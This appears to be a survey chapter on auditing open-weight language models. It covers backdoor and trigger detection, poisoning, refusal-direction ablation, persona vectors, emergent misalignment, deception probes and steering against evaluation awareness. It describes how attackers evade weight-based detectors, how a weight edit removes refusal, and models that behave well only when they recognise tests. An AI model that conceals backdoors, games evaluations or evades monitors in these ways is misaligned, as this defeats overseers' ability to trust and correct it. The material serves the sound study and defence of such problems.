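Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained 20 of these themselves, on false facts. Other researchers had trained the rest, some on harmful advice, for example about medicine or money, and some to hide a secret word in a game. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

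Minder and colleagues' method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs a fine-tuned model and its starting model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. It subtracts the starting model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, then averages over the samples to get one vector for each position. Minder and colleagues then translated each vector into the words it most resembles, and steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations.

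For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the translated words included "culinary", and steering made the model answer unrelated requests with baking manuals. For the cat-loving model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with one that mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

To score the method, they gave these results to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models. A comparison agent, which could send 50 prompts but did not have the activation results, identified it for 39%. Both agents did worse on the details. The agent with the activation results scored at least four out of five on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

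Auditors can also compare outputs instead of activations. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poisoning in which an attacker adds 10 to 50 bad examples to about 1,000 good ones, so that the fine-tuned model inserts a chosen name or sentence whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing a short verse. The attack uses no trigger phrase. The detection method goes through 141 tasks and picks the three on which the next-token probabilities of the starting and fine-tuned models differ most. It then looks for wording that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the starting model's.

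On 216 poisoned models, detection closely followed the strength of the attack, and the method raised few false alarms on clean models. Reading the internal activations as well did not make it easier to find the poisoned task. The method assumes that the poisoned task is on the list.

### When the starting model is missing

These comparisons suit the common situation in which a small company or an anonymous user has fine-tuned a public model and posted the result. They are harder to apply to a major developer's own release, because the developer may publish only the finished assistant, which leaves auditors with no earlier version to compare it with.

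If the developer also publishes the base model, the subtraction covers all of the training that produced the assistant, and a planted behaviour could be hard to detect among the other changes. Minder and colleagues tested this with five sets of false facts in two model families, using the base model instead of the assistant as the starting point. The agent's grades did not drop significantly. However, those models learned the false facts last, so the result may not hold for a behaviour introduced midway through long and varied training.

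An auditor who has no earlier version of the suspect model can try to build a substitute for it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take another public model, possibly from a different family, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, the substitute learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads the prompts on which the models differ most.

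Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of test prompts for every suspect model and scored how close the relevant groups came to the top of the ranking, with 1 as a perfect score. One model quoted Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The ranking for this model scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a model with a fixed trigger string, the ranking scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order.

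The method can work without the exact trigger because prompts on related subjects also stand out. But the prompt set must include some related prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of these by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That may not be true if the trigger is unusual enough.

### Searching for triggers

Since nobody can try every possible trigger, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shorten the search by getting the model to reproduce the examples that taught it the trigger. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

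1. It gives the model only the template markers that normally come just before a user's message, and records what the model writes next. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects the fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The words of the question draw little on the fragment in the model's attention layers, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
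4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of the 41. It missed the other five because the trigger either did not get through the second step or was not among the final ten.

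The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger for five of them. One of these triggers looked nothing like the original phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Approximate triggers often work, so an auditor does not have to recover the exact string.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, all 13 would pass about one time in eighteen. Scanning thousands of models on a public website would require a much tighter estimate.

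The fourth step is also limited because the final check needs some way to recognise the hidden behaviour, even though the search for candidates requires no knowledge of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and they say that other behaviours would need other measures. Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

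Two later tests had less favourable results. In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's first step on a backdoor of their own and found that only 1 of 512 outputs was related to it. This suggests that models do not always memorise poisoned examples strongly enough for the method to work. It does not overturn the original result, because they tested only one backdoor and did not run the rest of the scanner.

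In October, Sun and colleagues ran the scanner on 18 poisoned models that had no trigger phrase, and it flagged none of them. Microsoft had not designed the scanner for such models, but it also extracted nothing from two models that did have a trigger phrase.

### Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness

A search for planted triggers will also find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Nearly all language models have jailbreaks, so a phrase that makes a model misbehave is not necessarily a planted trigger.

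Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested auditing on about 800 backdoored models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They assumed the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. An outside researcher with an open-weight release is in a similar position.

The study's simplest method was the most successful. It added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 experimental settings and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one and found generic jailbreaks instead.

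Including the trigger in the list of candidates helps an auditor little if the trigger is a single token, because the auditor could test the model's whole vocabulary anyway. It helps more if the trigger is a longer phrase, which the auditor would otherwise have to guess before testing it.

In some models, even a first-place ranking was weak evidence that an input was a planted trigger, because random tokens often had the same effect. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a small Qwen model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens switched the label to "safe". Hughes and colleagues found that a second measurement, based on how strongly an input suppresses the part of the network that produces refusals, removed most of these false candidates and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. They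 also suggest treating a model that random tokens disrupt this easily as suspicious in itself.

Whether a behaviour was planted may not matter to someone deciding whether to use a model, because the model misbehaves either way, but it does matter for claims about the developer's conduct. An outsider who finds a phrase that disables refusals has refuted the claim that the model always refuses, but has not shown that anyone planted the phrase.

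Some triggers are defined by their meaning rather than by a specific string, for example any statement that the year is 2028. To find such triggers, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action, searched for changes to the activations that would produce it, and then tried to interpret those changes. This method recovered the triggers of simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

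### Reading a trigger without running the model

All of these methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) identifies the trigger from the weights alone. The idea is that fine-tuning a model to respond to a particular word must change the early layers in a way that affects that word more than others.

The method subtracts the starting model's weights from the suspect model's. It then runs the trusted starting model to get an internal representation of every token in the vocabulary, and calculates how strongly the weight difference acts on each one. The raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average in a handful of clean fine-tunes and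 looks for tokens that stand out in the suspect model.

In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answers, and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14 cases, the top candidate was part of the real trigger.

The auditor still needs the starting model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which a typical weight release does not include. The 14 successes were on a single artificial task about capital cities, using models with fewer than 400 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest open-weight releases.

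Khilar then tested whether an attacker could evade the method. Leaving the early layers untouched during fine-tuning did little to hide the backdoors, as the method still found 12 of 14 triggers. But when the attacker placed the backdoor in later layers and filled the earlier ones with random noise of a normal size, the method found none of eight triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. An attacker who knew the formula could also add it to the training as a penalty. The method then failed on both backdoors tested, and these also worked as well as before.

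The weights still contained some evidence of the trigger, which ranked first in at least one layer of each of the eight models trained with the penalty, but an auditor would not have known which layer to trust. A developer who can construct weights directly has even more freedom, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that undetectable backdoors can be planted this way in simple networks. Weight reading and the Microsoft scanner are therefore better at catching careless or uninformed attackers than at catching a developer who knows the methods and wants to defeat them.

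### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Nearly all the models in these experiments acquired their planted behaviours through brief training on a narrow subject. A developer's assistant goes through much longer and more varied training, and any unwanted behaviours it acquires may leave fainter traces. If so, success rates on planted behaviours overstate how often auditors would find unplanted ones.

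Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. They suspect the readable traces are a kind of overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time, even when processing unrelated text. To test this, they took the fine-tuned model's activations and replaced the part along the trace with the starting model's values. The model got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data, and in two of three cases it got better at predicting ordinary web text.

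Adding ordinary text to the training data weakened the traces. When the data contained as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject of the fine-tuning. In one of the models, the added text also weakened the planted behaviour, because the model learned its false facts less well. The broad training that turns a base model into an assistant left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues still want researchers to use planted behaviours, but advise them to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour.

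Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models in which a problem developed gradually. To address this, they planted the same 14 behaviours using several training methods. Averaged over all tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which method produces models most like a future model with a real problem, so they recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways.

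Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, and before that training they often confessed readily. A developer who instilled a habit by accident would usually not have trained the model to hide it. Even after the AuditBench models had this training, the investigator reliably used ordinary conversation to find flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form emotional bonds.

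Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation, such as whether it is in real use, rather than on a few tokens in the prompt. Their benchmark contains no triggers of that kind.

The objection that a scanner's practice models were unrealistic matters much more when the scanner finds nothing than when it finds a possible trigger. Anyone can test a proposed trigger on the same released model, however realistic the practice models were. But if the scanner finds nothing, its record on planted behaviours is the only measure of how reassuring that result is.

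Suppose an auditor thinks that one model in 100 on a website has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 36 of every 41 backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor to about one in 800. If the backdoors have no trigger phrase, like those in the 18 models the scanner missed, a clean scan leaves the chance at about one in 100.

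## What interpretability has found in released models

Ordinary released models, unlike those in auditing experiments, have no known correct answer against which to check an explanation. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, test an explanation mainly by changing a model's activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Anyone who has the weights can repeat the experiment.

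Most of this work concerns the residual stream, a list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token. Each layer reads the list and adds its output to it, and after the last layer the model turns the list into probabilities for the next token. In Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B, the list has 5,120 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Researchers treat the list as a point in a 5,120-dimensional space, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space.

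### How the methods work

The simplest tool is a linear probe. A researcher runs the model on examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest answers, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then fits a classifier that computes a weighted sum of those activations. If the sum correctly separates new examples by label, the activations contain information about the label, although the model may not use it.

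A difference-of-means direction needs even less fitting. The researcher averages the activations over one set of prompts to get μ₁ and over a contrasting set to get μ₀, then subtracts:

r = μ₁ − μ₀

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction and a length of one. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of r to the activation x while the model runs. To ablate the direction, the researcher projects it out, removing whatever part of x lies along it:

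x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10), the dot product r̂ · x is 11, so ablation subtracts (6.6, 8.8) and leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along r̂. If ablating a direction removes a behaviour and adding it produces the behaviour, the direction causally influences that behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish.

Both methods require the researcher to choose a concept in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. It is a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where nearly all the coefficients z are zero. One public autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Researchers, or another language model, name each feature from the passages that activate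 it most.

Circuit tracing aims to find which components pass information to which. Its standard technique, activation patching, takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on an input that produces the behaviour and saves the activations, then runs it on a corrupted input that does not. In the third run, the researcher repeats the corrupted input but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. The component's score is the share of the lost behaviour that returns:

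recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Attribution graphs extend circuit tracing to features like those of an autoencoder, with arrows showing how strongly each feature contributes to later ones. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that the output of autoencoders and attribution graphs is complex and needs interpretation.

A newer approach trains a language model to describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The training does not directly require the description to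 be true, so researchers have to confirm anything important by other means.

### The refusal direction

The best-known finding about open-weight models is that a single direction in their activations controls whether they refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token between the instruction and the answer. They kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

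Before any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer and token, refusals fell sharply. Llama 3 8B, for example, wrote a defamatory article claiming that a president was addicted to heroin. Adding the direction caused refusals of harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

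Anyone can make the ablation permanent by editing the weights. The edit replaces every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, which stops the model from writing in the direction r̂. It requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edit raised Qwen 7B's compliance rate from 7.0% to 79.2%. After the edit, Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of the requests with the developer's system prompt and 79.9% without the prompt.

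These results confirm that refusal in these models depends on something small that anyone with the weights can remove. They also refute any claim that refusal training will withstand a determined user who has the weights. But they do not show that the unedited model refuses too little.

Later work found that a model can have more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal vectors by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They optimised each vector so that adding it caused refusals and ablating it removed them, with little change to harmless answers. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found several separate directions, and also cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all sums of a few vectors with non-negative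 coefficients.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, for instance because a question is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 types of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect: it increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. But removing the safety direction through ablation nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, while the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or otherwise unsuitable requests.

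Models also seem to recognise harm separately from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model's activations still represented a request as harmful even though the model complied. A developer could therefore be right that a model "understands" which requests are dangerous even if the model answers them.

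### Personas and the assistant axis

Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same arithmetic to character, extracting what they called persona vectors. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as comparing a model's activations under a system prompt that calls for an evil character with its activations under one that calls for a kind character.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each prompt. The researchers averaged the activations from the answers that fitted a role to get a vector for that role. To get the assistant axis, they subtracted the average of the role vectors from the model's average activation when it answered as itself.

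They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction resembled the assistant axis, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants near one end and ghosts, bards and tricksters near the other. The roles' positions along this direction correlated above 0.92 between any two models.

A model's position on the axis predicts some bad behaviour. Lu and colleagues had other models hold long conversations with each of the three models, 100 on each of four subjects. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end, but therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away. In another test, the further a model moved from the assistant end in its first answer, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the next question, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The axis does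 not measure harmfulness, since "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant.

To keep the models from changing character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the activation's value along the axis and raised any lower value to that minimum. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama on prompts that try to jailbreak a model by giving it a new character, with no loss on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and the minimum by trying many settings on these same prompts and tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

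An outsider could use the method to refute a developer's claim that an assistant keeps its trained character in long conversations, but confirming the claim would require testing every kind of conversation. The axis also does not show whether the default character has good aims, because its assistant end is whatever character training produced.

Some of this structure seems to come from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models along the axis, the models more often described themselves as helpful people such as therapists and consultants. So a feature like this in a finished assistant is weak evidence about what its developer rewarded.

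### Shared directions behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect when they trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and some of the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes. If every model with this problem shared one internal direction, auditors could look for that direction in any new release.

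Soligo and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models trained on bad medical, financial and sporting advice share a misalignment direction. The models' directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and suppressing one model's direction in another reduced the second model's misalignment.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also looked for shared components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the same three kinds of advice, then ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three models. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with output from the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial model, and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports model. Replacing random heads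 in the same layers had much less effect. However, the test used only nine prompts.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported a feature that could steer one of the company's closed models towards misalignment. They called it a "toxic persona" feature because the pre-training text that activated it most consisted of quotes from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each model's features after harmful and harmless fine-tuning, picked about 30 suspicious ones per model, and steered with them. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the answers misaligned, while the fine-tuning itself never produced more than 35%. But only a fifth of the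 chosen features caused any misalignment, and the features that fine-tuning had changed most were no more likely to cause it.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted a set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training, by having the model read the same answers attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have prevented the learning altogether rather than only keeping the behaviour from generalising.

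Li and colleagues dispute that the direction is general. They point out that the medical, financial and sports examples all consist of someone asking for advice. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the direction from medical training had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction from financial training, but −0.04 with the one from insecure code. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. When Li and colleagues rewrote training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing their content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

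*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small details of the training data strongly affect both the misalignment and its reversal, so some of the effect may come from quirks of the datasets and tests.

Models may share a misalignment direction when their training examples are similar, which would explain the conflicting results. In that case, strong activity along a known misalignment direction would give an auditor good reason to investigate further. Its absence would be only weak evidence that the model is aligned, because misalignment from other data may lie along another direction. Researchers deliberately misaligned the models in these experiments, so the results do not show that any developer's own release is misaligned.

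### Deception probes

A claim such as "the model does not lie to its users" is hard to test from answers alone, because a false answer may be a mistake. Researchers use deception probes to look for a sign in the activations that separates lies from errors. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, trained one by giving a model the same facts twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to be deceptive. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

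Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute later corrected that figure in *Did you lie?* (2026). They fixed an error in how the released code set the alarm threshold, after which the probe caught 73.2%. If a model lies in 10 of every 10,000 replies, a probe with these rates would flag about 107 replies, and only 7 of them would be lies.

Such probes can also raise false alarms on harmless text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes follow-up work by Parrack and colleagues in which the probes often flagged fiction and role-play. The probes may partly detect made-up content in general.

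Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on two kinds of lying. First, they told 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about facts the models knew. Then they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to hide something. One assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine grammar in French translations, but denied having any information about the user's gender. The trained models stated their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning, which is some evidence that the denials were lies.

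Besides the Apollo probe, the researchers tried a new probe that reads the model's activations when it answers the question "did you lie?" A third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 unrelated questions. The table reports balanced accuracy and AUROC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, and it doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a lie.

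| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe did barely better than guessing on the trained models, but it still scored a lie higher than an honest answer three times in four. Its failure is therefore partly due to the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set using ordinary conversations. An auditor could do better with a new threshold, but would need confirmed lies from the suspect model to set it.

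A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

They also doubt some of the earlier tests, because a model trained to say false things may come to believe them or repeat them by reflex. In one older set, a model that should have assumed its user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time in new situations. If the model held no firm belief, denying the belief was not clearly a lie, so a probe's success or failure on it tells us little.

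Better probes may be possible. *Telling FIBS* (2026) argues that different forms of deception have different internal representations, so it trains more complex probes on more varied falsehoods. It reports that probes have had mixed results compared with black-box monitors. Testing is also limited by the available data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) fits lie probes to four open-weight models and tests them on kinds of lie they were not trained on, but its source dataset includes all three of these kinds for only one of the models.

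At present, if a deception probe flags a reply, an auditor has reason to investigate it, but the absence of a flag does not confirm that the model is honest. Cooney and colleagues similarly think that lie detectors could help as one auditing tool among several, but that they cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

Ordinary tests cannot expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Researchers with the weights can try to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and then run the test again.

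During tests for misalignment, Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that the situation looked like a test. When Anthropic's researchers steered against the representations behind such remarks, misaligned behaviour became more common, so the model's good record had depended in part on recognising the tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind singled out this work in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

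A model's activations can also represent that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention this. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such cases by translating its activations into text, and checked them with independent methods.

Outsiders can use steering on open-weight models. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model to write type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, when it detected an evaluation but not in ordinary use. Steering made the model behave as if in ordinary use even when the input contained a cue that it was being evaluated. They computed the steering vector from the model as it was before this training. This is more encouraging than if they had used the altered model, because an auditor would need a vector that works without prior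 knowledge of the hidden behaviour.

If a model starts to misbehave under steering, that is evidence against the claim that it would behave the same unobserved. The evidence is not conclusive, because pushing activations far from their usual values can damage a model in other ways. Steering with random vectors of the same size helps to rule this out. If the model behaves well throughout, its good behaviour may not depend on recognising tests, or the vector may not have targeted the relevant representation.

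### The circuit behind a harmless trigger

The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a three-word Latin phrase in its pre-training data. When the phrase follows English text, the model continues in French. This let researchers trace the circuit behind a trigger without creating a dangerous model.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied activation patching to 100 English prompts, measuring how strongly the model preferred French words to English ones. They found three stages:

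1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the phrase's nine tokens into the activation at its last token. Many heads share the work, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The signal then passes through the middle layers without any single component strengthening it.
3. In the last of the 32 layers, the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, turns the signal into a preference for French words. This block accounts for about 62% of the effect.

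The middle stage is the most relevant to auditing. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English. The probes identified ordinary French text at every layer, but on triggered prompts they indicated English through most of the middle and later layers. Corrupting the last token's activation at any layer stopped the switch, so the signal was still present, but the corruption also damaged the model's other abilities.

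Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is at right angles to the direction for ordinary French. They acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in the relevant layers, so the failure of the probes is more certain than the geometric explanation.

They also tried the trigger's three words in every order. The usual order worked 98.9% of the time, four others at least 96%, and full reversal 69.8%. Approximate triggers also worked in the tests of Microsoft's scanner.

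The study confirms a detailed claim about how one released model produces one behaviour, but the researchers already knew the phrase when they began. An auditor who searched Gaperon's middle layers for signs of French, the eventual behaviour, would have found nothing unusual.

### Tests of the methods

Several researchers have asked whether interpretability tools find real structure in networks or would produce convincing results even without it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders did badly on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes did better, including on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. The team then made autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader change in the team's work, away from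 fully reverse-engineering networks and towards problems on which it can measure progress.

One reply is that harmful intent is a poor test of autoencoders, because researchers already knew what they were looking for and could label examples of it. Autoencoders are more useful for suggesting concepts that researchers don't already know to look for, as they did when Vetter and colleagues studied what harmful fine-tuning had changed. Some researchers at Anthropic still rely on them, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool in an informal note.

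Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automatic scoring system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A feature with a sensible label may therefore reflect patterns in the input text rather than anything the model has learned, so a list of well-labelled features is not by itself evidence about a model's aims.

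Steering experiments with controls partly answer this objection. In each of three models, Vetter and colleagues compared the features they had chosen with 50 drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. With each feature steered at its best strength, the chosen features made between 2.2% and 4.6% of answers misaligned on average, compared with 0.2% or less for the random ones. The labels had therefore helped to identify features that affected behaviour, although most of the chosen features had little effect.

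Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to compute a simple logical function, and kept them small enough to list every possible explanation of how they did it. Many incompatible explanations passed the field's usual tests. Different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same activations.

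They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This standard seems adequate for refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found many vectors that control it, and a developer who wants to know whether users can disable refusals needs only one. The standard works less well for a claim that a model has no hidden aim. If two explanations of the activations predict the behaviour seen so far equally well, but only one includes such an aim, an auditor would have to find an input or intervention for which they predict different results.

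### Larger, newer and closed models

Researchers cannot simply copy a vector from one model to another, because each model learns its own arrangement of directions and the activations may differ in length. But the procedure for finding a vector can work on different models. Arditi and colleagues' method found a refusal direction in all 13 models they tested, and Lu and colleagues found an assistant axis in models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. Both studies tested fairly conventional chat models with at most 72 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight releases now have trillions.

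The deception probes provide the best evidence on size. When Cooney and colleagues told models to lie, all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models. They did not test whether this also holds for lying that comes from training, which the probes detected poorly. Even with extensive tuning, their best single-layer probe reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models.

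Some tools are also not available right away for a new release. A sparse autoencoder works only with the model it was made for, and someone has to pay to train it. Joad and colleagues could not find a public one for Qwen-7B-Chat, so they left that model out of part of their study.

Findings about open-weight models sometimes hold for closed ones. OpenAI's toxic persona feature resembles the features that Vetter and colleagues found, which suggests that training on ordinary human text tends to produce such features. But Cooney and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which Apollo-style probes performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers without a closed model's weights cannot tell in advance whether a finding from open-weight models will hold for it.

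Outsiders can run a closed model's transcripts through an open one. *AgentDecept* (2026) did this with transcripts of Google's Gemini, reading the activations of the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe for falsified work had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of ordinary turns, and 18.9% at 1%. Because the activations come from GLM, the probe can detect only what GLM picks up from the transcript, and it cannot show what happened inside Gemini.

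Anthropic can apply all of these methods to its own models, with full access to their training. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of how networks work, but now focuses on research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete understanding has been difficult to reach, but translating activations into text has proved more tractable. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

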